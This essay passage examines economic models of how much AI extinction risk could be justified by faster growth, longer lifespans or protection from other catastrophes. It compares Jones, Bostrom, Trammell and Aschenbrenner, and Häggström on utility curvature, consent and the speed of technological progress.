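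The two attitudes seem to differ in practice. Trammell describes a well-known puzzle in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*. Many people hold bonds even though stocks pay much more on average, which suggests a very high γ. Yet people also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, which suggests a low γ, because with a high γ an extra dollar would be worth much less to them once they were richer. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their model can't separate the two attitudes and suggest using a more general kind of utility function in later work.

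The cutoff depends heavily on which behavior economists use to estimate γ. If investors' caution implied a γ of 10 (an illustrative value), Jones's cutoff for 10% growth would be 0.14%. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), it would be 36%.

Another test of γ is how much more people will pay for safety as they get richer. In Jones's formula, a 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a life by about γ + 1/v percent, where v is the value of a year of life. If v is 6, the rise should be about 1.2% for γ = 1, 1.7% for γ = 1.5 and 2.2% for γ = 2.

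The estimates are lower than γ = 2 would predict. According to Trammell, Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn's figures for young American men imply a rise of more than 1% between 1940 and 1980. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy put the rise at only 0.5% to 0.6%. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) take a range of 0.7% to 1.5% from reviews of many studies. By the formula above, that range corresponds to a γ of roughly 0.5 to 1.3.

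The range includes values on both sides of 1, so it doesn't establish whether utility has a ceiling, but it does count against γ = 2 and, less strongly, against γ = 1.5. Even at γ = 1.3, Jones's cutoff for 10% growth would be about 15%. This test deserves more weight here than investors' taste for bonds because it concerns how people trade money for survival. But richer people also differ from poorer ones in their jobs, their health and the goods they can buy, and the formula attributes the entire difference to consumption.

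All these estimates come from people's decisions about their own lives and money. Growiec and Prettner doubt that such figures apply to extinction, citing an evolutionary argument that people should be more averse to dangers that strike everyone together than to those that strike people separately. If that is right, using individual estimates would overstate the acceptable risk. Their model has no separate term for this aversion and can represent it only by raising γ, which also changes how much people gain from becoming richer.

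### Rich people, poor people and the people who decide

Jones shows that the gap between rich and poor people's attitudes to AI also depends on γ. The illustrative cutoffs below are for a single decision about AI that brings 10% growth. They apply if everyone's consumption grows at the same rate and a year of life is worth six years of consumption to someone who consumes as much as the average American.

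| Consumption (American average = 1) | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 1 | 36% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 34% | 2.4% |

With logarithmic utility, rich and poor people would accept nearly the same risk, because the richer person has only slightly more to lose. With γ = 2, the poorer person in the table would accept four times as much risk as the richer one.

Inequality also changes the cutoff for a planner who counts everyone equally. If half the population consumed 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the average would still be 1, but the planner's cutoff with γ = 2 would be 6.6% instead of 4.9%. Poorer people would gain more utility from growth than richer people, so a calculation based on the average person leaves out part of the benefit. The cutoff rises only if the growth reaches poorer people. If the owners of AI companies received most of it, the cutoff could be lower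 than 4.9%, because they would already be close to the utility ceiling.

The planner is imaginary, though, and Growiec and Prettner expect a few unusually risk-tolerant leaders to make the real decision. If any one of several companies could launch the AI alone, the others' caution would not prevent a launch. Suppose the leaders of four such companies had γ values of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Under Jones's assumptions, the highest risk they would accept for 10% growth would range from 36% for the first leader to 1.9% for the last, so the AI would be launched at any risk up to 36%.

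Growiec and Prettner use this point to give logarithmic utility a second interpretation. They suggest that even if most people have a γ above 1, the results for γ = 1 could represent a planner whose choices reflect some of the pressures that favor a gamble, such as competition. This interpretation may help predict what will happen, but it's a poor guide to what should happen, because a risk-tolerant person's control of a technology gives everyone else no reason to accept that person's cutoff.

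### New kinds of goods

Low cutoffs depend on a fixed ceiling on utility, and Trammell doubts that the ceiling is fixed. He imagines a medieval kingdom in which horses are the only good. Its economists would find that more horses bring people closer to some maximum utility, and might conclude that growth could never take anyone past it. But a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with a million horses and nothing else. The maximum was only what people could get from horses, and new kinds of goods raised it.

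In his model, utility is a sum over all the goods available. With γ above 1, the utility from each good has a ceiling, but doubling the number of goods doubles the total utility that people can reach. A new product raises this total ceiling only if it does something that no quantity of the old goods could do. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not raise it, because two ordinary loaves provide the same thing.

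If AI created enough such goods, the cutoffs could rise a great deal. In Jones's model with γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of 7.1%. If successful AI also raised the ceiling by a quarter, from 7 to 8.75, the cutoff would be 26%. If it doubled the ceiling, the cutoff would be 54%. These figures assume that the ceiling would never rise without AI, but people have been inventing new goods for centuries. Only the goods that AI adds, or brings sooner, should count in its favor.

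New goods also make the growth rate a less reliable measure of what AI offers. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by only 1% a year. People are better off because they have music as well as the same amount of food as before. But as they spend a larger share of their money on music, measured growth falls toward 1%. An AI that brought 10% growth by producing more of the same goods could be worth less than one that brought slower growth and many new goods.

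Trammell and Jones have tried to measure whether the ceiling has risen in the past. The value of a statistical life equals the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of one more dollar. Interest rates provide an estimate of how fast the utility of a dollar falls, because people who save must expect the interest to make up for that fall and for the wait. So the yearly growth of lifetime utility is

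growth in the value of a life + discount rate − interest rate.

From 1940 to 2024, the American figures are 6.0% + 1% − 4.7%, or 2.3% a year. Lifetime utility would then have risen more than fivefold. Under the usual method, which applies a fixed utility function to measured consumption, it only about doubled. Trammell and Jones think a natural explanation is that new and better goods have raised the upper bound on utility.

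This evidence is suggestive but fragile. Trammell and Jones report that if the correct interest rate were four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Even their main estimate shows it falling 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, a period that brought personal computers, the internet and smartphones. Part of that fall may be an artifact, because they combine estimates of the value of life that end in 1980 with a government figure for 2024 that comes from a different method.

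Adding up utility across goods also leaves out the limit on people's time. People have a fixed number of hours in a day, so any time they spend on new entertainments must come from something else. If time limits utility, new goods might raise its upper bound much less than the model implies.

Some new goods avoid that problem by giving people more time. Trammell and Jones mention Nathan Rothschild, who had nearly everything money could buy but died of an infection in 1836, before antibiotics existed.

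## When the benefit is longer life

Antibiotics would have given Rothschild more years to live. Those extra years aren't subject to the diminishing returns that limit how much consumption can improve a single year. An AI that lengthened lives could therefore justify much larger risks than one that only made people richer.

Jones explains the difference by saying that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk. In his first model, a person survives the next T years with probability e^(−(δ + m)T), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction from AI and m is the ordinary death rate, so only the sum of the two matters. Suppose an AI brings a 0.3% yearly risk of extinction but cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Each person's total risk of dying falls from 1% a year to 0.8%, so the AI makes everyone safer, whatever their γ.

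### Halving the death rate

Jones calculates cutoffs for longer life with his second model, in which people decide once whether to adopt the AI. Without the AI, the ordinary death rate is 1% a year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Successful AI halves that rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The middle column of cutoffs in the table is illustrative and uses Jones's formula with growth kept at its ordinary 2%.

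| γ | Cutoff for 10% growth alone | Cutoff for longer life alone (illustrative) | Cutoff for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

For γ = 2, the value of the future is still 7/r − 1/(r + g), but r includes the ordinary death rate, so halving that rate lowers r from 2% to 1.5%. With 10% growth, the future is then worth 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, compared with 325 without AI. The cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

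The cutoff for longer life alone hardly depends on γ. When γ is very high, extra consumption is worth almost nothing, so a year of life has about the same utility with or without AI. The value of the future is then that utility divided by r, and the cutoff is

a* = 1 − 1.5%/2% = 25%.

No amount of risk aversion about consumption can lower it. With an illustrative γ of 10, faster growth alone would justify a risk of only 0.14%, but faster growth and longer life together would justify 25.1%.

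The 25% limit depends on the discount rate. For illustration, it would fall to 12.5% if the discounting part of r were 3% instead of 1%, and rise to 50% if that part were zero, because people would live twice as long and every year would count equally. Jones's planner also adds up everyone alive at each date, so part of the benefit comes from a larger population. But the same 25% limit would apply to a single person who discounted their own future at 1% a year.

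Even small improvements in health are worth a lot in this model. If AI lowered the death rate by only a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, and did nothing for growth, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be about 5%, as much risk as 10% growth forever would justify. An evaluator with γ of 2 or more should therefore care much more about AI's effect on medicine than about its effect on the economy. But Jones assumes, rather than derives, that an AI powerful enough to produce 10% growth would also reduce mortality, and he picks a halving of the death rate to show how much this could matter.

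### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom assumes a far larger gain. In his go/no-go model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. People alive today have an average of 40 years left, roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people have an average of roughly 1,400 years left (1/0.0007). They still die of accidents and other causes, half of them within about 970 years.

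Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − a) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *a* below about 97%. The exact death rate makes little difference. Bostrom gives a range of 0.05% to 0.08% for healthy young adults, which corresponds to between 1,250 and 2,000 years of life and to cutoffs between 96.8% and 98%. He considers the estimate conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides.

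The cutoff is much lower if AI doesn't stop aging. Bostrom also considers a success that raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, which makes the cutoff 1 − 40/60, or 33%. This is still far above most estimates of the risk. An average gain of just over two years would justify a 5% chance that everyone dies immediately.

Bostrom allows for life after a successful launch to be better as well as longer. If each year were twice as good as a year today, the cutoffs would rise to 98.6% for 1,400 years and 67% for 60 years. Greater wealth alone could not double the value of a year for someone with γ = 2, who already has six-sevenths of the maximum utility. The improvement would have to come from something else, such as better health or new kinds of goods.

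Discounting has a larger effect. About 93% of the expected years after a successful launch are more than a century away. At a discount rate of 3%, which Bostrom uses in many of his later calculations, an average of 40 years is worth about 18 undiscounted years and an average of 1,400 is worth about 33. In this illustrative calculation, the go/no-go cutoff falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% cutoff therefore applies only if people care about their lives in the distant future almost as much as they care about next year.

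### Diminishing returns to years of life

People might also value additional years less when they already expect to have many. Bostrom suggests that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. He uses the same formula for years of life that economists use for consumption, with its own curvature, η. Immediate death has a utility of zero, and the go/no-go cutoff becomes

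a* = 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−η).

Bostrom applies this curvature in his models of when to launch. The cutoffs below apply it to the simpler choice between launching now and never. Those for η above zero are illustrative.

| η | Cutoff if success brings 1,400 years | Cutoff if success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 4% |

Health economists have estimated η from how people value shorter and longer lives. Bostrom reports estimates that correspond to values between 0.15 and 0.35, and uses 0.26 as his middle case. Within that range, the cutoff for 1,400 years is between 90% and 95%, so curvature has little effect, though its effect is very large at η = 0.9.

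These values are easier to judge in terms of doublings. Going from 40 years to 1,400 means doubling a person's remaining life just over five times. Bostrom writes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Someone with η = 0.26 would also refuse, but would accept if the chance of death were 40% instead of 50%. That still seems like much more risk than most people would take.

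Suppose a person would accept at most a 10% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. This implies an η of about 0.85 and a cutoff of 42% for 1,400 years. If they would accept only a 1% chance for each doubling, the cutoff would be 5%. The health economics estimates presumably reflect choices among ordinary lifespans, so applying them to a gain of more than a thousand years is a large extrapolation. It could be wrong in either direction, but the coin toss suggests that an η of 0.26 is too low for a gamble with immediate death.

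The formula can't describe every kind of caution. If η were 1, immediate death would be infinitely bad, and a person would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of it in exchange for a million years of life. But people accept small risks of death for much smaller benefits, such as when they cross the road to visit a friend. A very cautious person who still takes small risks may instead think there is a limit to how much good extra years can do.

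### The full cup

Such a limit works like the ceiling on utility from consumption. If the years a person already expects to live provide 90% of all the value that years could ever provide, the cutoff for longer life can't exceed 10%, however long life becomes. Bostrom discusses a version he calls the "full cup" view, in which a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, so dying earlier is bad but living much longer adds little.

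This differs from the "fair innings" view in bioethics, which is about fairness between people and holds that someone who dies before reaching a normal age has missed out on what others get. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be longer too, but a full cup would still be about seventy years.

In an illustrative calculation, a 30-year-old expects to live 37 of the next 40 years on average, given the chance of an early death. The death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch would raise this to 39.4 years. If years beyond age seventy counted for nothing, the cutoff would be about 6%. If every year also became twice as good, it would be 53%. Bostrom accepts that the full-cup view would remove much of the benefit of superintelligence and favor waiting longer, although the hope of better lives would remain.

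But Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness, pain and the loss of friends. Extra years might be very attractive to people who had the health of a 20-year-old and whose friends and families were still alive. He also cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those who were still alive a year later would give up even less.

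The patients' answers are good evidence that life remains valuable after seventy, even in poor health, but they don't show how much a person would value their 300th year. They are also evidence against the idea that better health would double the value of each year. Someone who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health must think their present life is at least eleven-twelfths as good, so for these patients, excellent health would improve each year by no more than about 9%.

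### Would success bring such long lives?

The figure of 1,400 years depends on the assumption that medicine could stop aging. Young adults' death rates show how long people would live if they didn't age, but they aren't evidence that anyone can stop aging. Bostrom expects superintelligence to make that possible by greatly speeding up biology and medicine, which is plausible but speculative.

The more risk-averse an evaluator is, the more confident they must be that a successful launch would extend life before they accept a given extinction risk. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and a 90% chance of leaving them with their present 40. The average is 176 years, so launching would raise life expectancy at any extinction risk below 77%, and a risk-neutral evaluator would launch. The cutoff falls to 56% with η = 0.26 and to 4% with η = 0.9.

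The treatments might also arrive slowly. In the go/no-go model, the death rate falls as soon as people launch the AI. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom argues that systems slightly less capable than superintelligence would probably not reduce mortality quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and more time to reach the whole world. Some of these delays could also slow a superintelligence's treatments. If the treatments took 20 years to arrive, about 39% of the people now alive would die first. Average life expectancy would still be about 865 years, and the cutoff would fall only to 95%.

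An average doesn't show who benefits. If only one person in ten received the treatment, the average would be the same 176 years as before, and a risk of up to 77% would again be acceptable under the model. The other nine would face the danger of extinction and gain no extra years. Curvature reduces the value of very long lives for a few, but a planner who used η = 0.26 would still accept a 56% risk on behalf of everyone.

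### Does longer life require superintelligence?

All the cutoffs so far compare superintelligence with a future in which lifespans don't improve. People might instead get longer lives from ordinary medicine or from narrower AI that is too limited to cause extinction. Suppose these alternatives have a probability p of giving people now alive the same long lives that superintelligence would. The cutoff is then

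(1 − p) × (cutoff without the alternatives).

If p were 50%, the 97% cutoff would fall to 49%, and the 30% cutoff for η = 0.9 would fall to 15%. This assumes, for simplicity, that the alternatives would work equally soon.

Narrower AI already helps discover drugs. On September 9, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in what it calls the world's first Phase III trial of a drug from generative AI. The drug, rentosertib, is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that patients who took 60 milligrams a day in an earlier Phase IIa trial could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more air on average after 12 weeks.

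In this drug's development, AI has sped up the search for a candidate more than the testing that follows. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI has taken the company from nothing to a drug candidate in as little as nine months, but that "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each at about 50 sites. The company expects the first results in December 2029 and hopes for approval by September 2030, more than ten years after it identified the target protein.

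Rentosertib is a drug for one lung disease, which is far from a treatment for aging, and it may still fail. Zhavoronkov eventually wants to treat aging itself. Proffitt reports that he thinks the protein could play a part in more than 60 conditions and "looks like a longevity target", but he says that proving this will take many more experiments. So rentosertib is evidence that people can get some medical benefits from AI without superintelligence, but it doesn't show that they can get 1,400 years of life that way.

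A superintelligence might speed up the slow stage, for example by predicting a drug's effects so well that shorter trials would be enough. But doctors still could not observe in five years whether a treatment adds centuries to a person's life, so they would have to rely on signs that the body was aging more slowly. Superintelligence would therefore probably help more with discovering treatments than with proving that they work.

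Jones mentions protein folding and drug discovery as signs that an AI capable of producing very fast growth would also reduce mortality. But the systems behind these advances pose no extinction risk, which suggests that people could get part of the benefit without the danger. Only the remaining benefit should count in favor of the riskier AI. As an illustration, a planner might expect safer systems to lower the death rate from 1% to 0.6%, and superintelligence to lower it to 0.5%. In Jones's model, the highest extinction risk this planner would accept is about 6%, instead of 25%.

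Bostrom accepts that an anti-aging breakthrough could come from less advanced AI, specialized uses of advanced AI, or research without AI. He treats this possibility as a reason to wait longer before launching, and thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away. He doesn't estimate its probability, although his go/no-go cutoff falls in direct proportion to it.

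The chance of living until ordinary medicine can stop aging also differs between people. Suppose it is 60% for a 20-year-old with 60 years left and 5% for an 80-year-old with eight years left. Launching now would raise the younger person's life expectancy at any extinction risk below 38%, and the older person's at any risk below 94%. These chances are illustrative, but they show that results for an average person with 40 years left are a poor guide to what either of them should want.

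### Killing 97% of people to lengthen the lives of 3%

The go/no-go model has a disturbing implication if *a* stands for the share of people who die, as Bostrom allows. For example, a treatment might give 3% of the world's population 1,400 more years each, but only if the other 97% died now. Average remaining life would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than today's 40, so the treatment would be an improvement by the model's measure.

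Almost everyone would find this deal monstrous. Yet a 97% chance of extinction seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because about 250 million people would survive the mass killing and could have children. So it is hard to reject the killing and accept the gamble unless something besides years of life distinguishes them.

Bostrom answers that the go/no-go model shows when launching would increase life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. The model leaves out how the extra years are distributed and whether later years are worth less, so he goes on to build more complicated ones. He also writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He is right about the model, so nobody should quote 97% as the risk humanity ought to accept. It is the cutoff only for someone who cares about nothing except average years of life.

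Giving each extra year of life less value than the last does not remove the problem. With η = 0.26, killing up to 93% of people for the sake of the rest would still count as an improvement, because each person's years are valued separately and then added up. Concern for equality would count against this trade, since the survivors would have centuries and everyone else nothing. It would not count against launching AI in the same way, because a failed launch would kill everyone.

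Bostrom has suggested that deliberately killing people may also be morally different from letting a dangerous technology develop. Many people would say that killing someone to benefit another person is wrong even when it produces more years of life overall. But this distinction gives only limited support to a launch, because the people who launched a superintelligence would knowingly put billions of lives at risk, even though they would not intend anyone's death.

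### Would people accept the gamble?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that they would wonder whether the questioner was on drugs rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

He is guessing what people would say, not reporting a survey result. If he is right, their answers would imply an η above 0.99, far outside the range that Bostrom takes from health economics. Such extreme risk aversion seems unlikely to come only from how they value extra years of life. They might not believe they would get the reward, or not want to live that long. They might also care about their children and humanity's survival.

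Häggström similarly criticizes Bostrom's method for mostly counting people's well-being and leaving out much of what else they want. Bostrom does discuss concern for other people, pointing out that a grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But they do so only among people already alive, and a person who also wants humanity to continue has a further reason to wait, with no matching reason to hurry.

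A defender of the calculation could reply that people are confused about their own interests and would choose the gamble if they understood it. Häggström regards this as unacceptable paternalism when the gamble might carry a 95% chance that everyone dies. The reply is more reasonable for small risks. People who refuse a 1% risk of death for a likely gain of several decades of life may be making a mistake, as may a patient who refuses a necessary and fairly safe operation.

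Existing surveys don't settle the matter. In polls, more American adults support a pause in AI research than oppose one, but respondents weren't asked to weigh extinction against centuries of extra life. The health studies cover length of life, but only a person's own, not a danger to everyone. A useful survey would have to vary the extinction risk, the number of extra years and the chance of getting them by safer means.

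Even if most people would accept the gamble, someone would still need to ask for their consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's closest relatives. The passenger would refuse. Anyone who used Bostrom's calculation would refuse too, because a 1% chance of losing 40 years of life is an expected loss of almost five months, far more than the five minutes saved. The example is more persuasive about consent, since even this driver asks before taking the risk.

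Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, rather than of every person on Earth, which would amount to a ban. Majority consent would still be a far stricter condition than any cutoff in these models, where a planner can act without asking anyone. But refusing would also affect people who had not agreed to it. The taxi passengers lose five minutes if they say no, whereas a dying person who wanted superintelligence could lose their only chance of a longer life because a majority voted against it.

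## When AI also lowers the risk of other catastrophes

Even an evaluator who doesn't value extra wealth or longer life may have a reason to deploy superintelligence, because it could protect people from nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous future technologies.

### When only survival matters

Suppose an evaluator cares only about whether humanity is still alive in a hundred years. If people refuse the AI, other causes kill everyone with probability b. If they deploy it and it works, that probability falls to b′. Humanity must then survive both the AI and the remaining dangers, which it does with probability (1 − a)(1 − b′). Deploying the AI raises the chance of survival when

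a < 1 − (1 − b)/(1 − b′).

Suppose the AI would cut the other risks from 8% a century to 0.8%. The cutoff is then 1 − 0.92/0.992, or 7.3%. Humanity's chance of surviving the century with the AI is 94.2% if a is 5% and 89.3% if a is 10%, compared with 92% without the AI. The cutoff can never be higher than b, because the AI can at most eliminate the other risks.

Curvature has no effect on this cutoff. If U is the utility of survival and D the utility of extinction, then deploying rather than refusing changes expected utility by

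(U − D) × [(1 − a)(1 − b′) − (1 − b)].

A different utility function changes the size of U − D, but the sign of the result depends on the term in square brackets, which contains only probabilities. Someone with logarithmic utility and someone with a γ of 10 therefore have the same cutoff. Both choices are gambles with the same two outcomes, and one has better odds, so risk aversion gives no reason to prefer the path without AI.

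Curvature matters again once AI brings benefits besides survival. The illustrative table below combines protection from other catastrophes with Jones's cutoffs for 10% growth. For simplicity, it assumes that those catastrophes would also strike at the start.

| γ | Cutoff for 10% growth alone | Cutoff for growth and protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 40% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 12% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 9.0% |
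| Extremely high | Almost 0% | 7.3% |

An evaluator who gains almost nothing from extra consumption should still accept up to a 7.3% risk, because the AI makes survival more likely.

That figure treats extinction tomorrow as no worse than extinction in 99 years. But the AI would kill people at once, while the other dangers would come gradually, and many people now alive would die of ordinary causes first. If an evaluator counts only the remaining years of life of people now alive, the highest acceptable risk from the AI is (h − h′)/(m + h), where m is the yearly death rate from ordinary causes, and h and h′ are the yearly hazards from the other dangers without and with the AI. If m is 2.5%, the protection in the same example justifies a risk of only 2.9%. An evaluator who counts future generations would also need to know how long the other dangers will last.

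### How speed changes the total danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask a similar question about technology as a whole, which is whether faster progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely to happen eventually. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

The answer depends on whether the danger is mostly state risk or transition risk. State risk accumulates while the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as several countries having nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from moving to a new condition, such as by switching on an untested AI. Trammell guessed that most of today's danger is state risk in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), Aschenbrenner's post about an earlier version of the model. He thought that if the present hazard were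 1% a century, ending growth might lower it only to 0.8%, because the existing weapons and climate instability would remain.

If all the danger is state risk, faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 0.1% yearly hazard and then one with a 0.3% yearly hazard before it becomes safe. At normal speed, each stage lasts 50 years.

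| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each stage | 50 years | 25 years |
| Chance of catastrophe in the next 50 years | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Chance that a catastrophe ever happens | 18% | 9.5% |

Doubling the speed nearly doubles the danger over the next 50 years, because people reach the worse stage sooner, but it nearly halves the total danger. People alive today could reasonably prefer the slower path, while someone concerned about humanity's long-term survival should prefer the faster one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out in their slides (2025) that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology.

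Stopping permanently at today's level would be worst for long-term survival, because even a small constant hazard makes a catastrophe certain if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such shocks happened enough times, people would presumably fail to survive one of the repeats.

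The argument works only if technology eventually becomes safe enough. If it never does, a catastrophe eventually happens however fast it advances. The argument also gives much less reason to oppose a temporary pause than a permanent one. A ten-year pause would add about one percentage point of risk at a hazard of 0.1% a year, and about a tenth of a point at 1% a century.

### Why richer societies buy more safety

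Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect a safe stage. In their main model, technology determines the most that people could consume, Y. A planner chooses the fraction x that they actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The yearly hazard is

k × Y^α × x^β,

where k is a constant. They illustrate the model with α = 1 and β = 2. Doubling Y then doubles the hazard if people consume the same fraction as before. But if they keep their old standard of living and spend everything extra on safety, x halves, which divides the hazard by four. The two effects together leave the hazard at half its old level.

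The planner spends nothing on safety at first, because people are poor enough to need the extra consumption and the future is worth less than it will be later. The hazard therefore rises with technology. Once people are richer, the planner starts spending on safety, and the hazard can fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. A planner who expects faster growth also spends more on safety immediately, because there is a better future to protect.

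Curvature determines whether the hazard falls fast enough. Once the planner is buying safety, the best policy makes the hazard proportional to

c^(1−γ) / (value of the future).

In this model, long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1. With γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, so the value of the future eventually levels off. Each doubling of consumption then halves the hazard, and humanity has a positive chance of surviving indefinitely. With γ = 1, the hazard falls only because the future keeps getting more valuable, and it falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. With γ below 1, the hazard never approaches zero.

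A high γ has the opposite effect in Jones's model, where it makes faster growth a poor reason to risk extinction. Both results follow because rich people benefit little from more consumption, so they have little reason to risk extinction for it and lose little by giving some of it up for safety. But estimates of γ based on what people pay for safety as they get richer ranged from about 0.5 to 1.3, so they don't establish that the condition for survival holds.

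Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year. They set today's hazard at 0.1% a year, and it peaks about 25 years from now. In the simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival from today. They chose some of the numbers to produce a clear illustration, so the 65% isn't a forecast. After the peak, the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so halving it takes more than 170 years. More than 90% of the remaining danger comes after the peak.

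In this simulation, a sudden leap that brings technology forward by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Judged by survival alone, the leap would be worth taking only if its own risk of causing extinction were below about 1.1%. Permanently doubling the growth rate would help much more, at least halving the remaining cumulative hazard and raising the chance of survival to at least 80%. So the case for accepting a dangerous AI depends heavily on whether it would permanently speed up progress or just bring the same progress forward by a few years.

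### When faster progress is more dangerous

Transition risk weakens the case for faster progress. If each discovery carries a fixed risk, making discoveries faster means facing the danger sooner but leaves the total risk unchanged. People can reduce the total risk only by never making some discoveries. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the early ones, faster progress raises the total risk.

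When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed lies somewhere in between. Suppose, as an illustration, that transition risk per year rises with the square of the speed of progress and that safety policy stays the same. The growth rate that minimizes total danger is then

today's growth rate × √(state risk / transition risk),

with both risks measured at today's speed. If they are equal, today's speed is the safest. If transition risk is four times as large as state risk, the safest speed is half of today's. If it is a quarter as large, people should go twice as fast.

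Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write in their revised abstract that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the revised paper as saying that, with any state risk, this rate "remains positive". The newsletter concludes that people should express caution by steering rather than slowing down. That doesn't follow, because a positive rate can still be far below the present one, in which case caution would call for slowing growth without stopping it.

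AI itself poses both kinds of risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of operating a model from the danger of training a stronger one. If developers take longer to reach the same capability, the danger from operating models lasts longer, while the danger from training stays the same unless they use the time to make AI safer. Nobody has measured how much of the total danger comes from each. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the split as a parameter in an illustrative scenario.

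Safety policy can also change the result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that some safety measures protect against many experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater can detect an outbreak from any laboratory. With such measures, and with β = 2 and γ = 1.5, a brief acceleration would lower total transition risk even if the yearly danger rose with the fourth power of speed. This is true only after the planner has started paying for safety, and it doesn't apply to measures that each laboratory must buy separately, such as protective equipment.

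The results also assume that all technologies speed up together, or that safety policy adjusts to the new pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule. Humanity may survive if dangerous technology grows slowly enough for safety to stay ahead, but if that technology speeds up, the total hazard can become infinite.

AI could create this imbalance. One commenter on leopold's post mentions Yudkowsky's argument that researchers can divide up the work of building an unsafe AI more easily than that of building a safe one. Extra money and people would then speed up the unsafe project more. The commenter also points out that the graphs in the earlier model cover hundreds of years, whereas discussions of AI risk usually concern the next 20 to 100. People must survive that period to benefit from the safety that later wealth would buy.

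Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that their argument doesn't count against regulating risky technologies. Growth makes people safer in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. If a government could slow only the most dangerous AI research while medicine and other useful technology kept advancing, it would avoid much of the harm they attribute to a general slowdown.

### Countries that don't cooperate

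In 2020, another commenter on leopold's post quoted an objection by the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman argues that the earlier model assumes away most of the problem by treating safety as a decision the whole world makes together. Such a world, he says, would have no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared for a coronavirus pandemic after SARS, and its companies and countries would feel no competitive pressure to take risks with AI.

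Real governments bear only part of the harm they cause and get only part of the benefit when they prevent it. Suppose the world consists of 25 equal countries that each create a twenty-fifth of the danger and care only about their own citizens. At a given level of consumption, the hazard in the later model would be 25 times as high as under a single planner. Growth would still lower the hazard eventually, but to bring it down to the planner's level, people would have to become about 625 times richer if γ = 1.5, or 25 times richer if γ = 2.

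War could be worse than this calculation suggests. Shulman thinks countries buy weapons because they fear conquest, no matter how rich they are. Growth gives them more money for weapons as well as safety, so the hazard might not fall at all.

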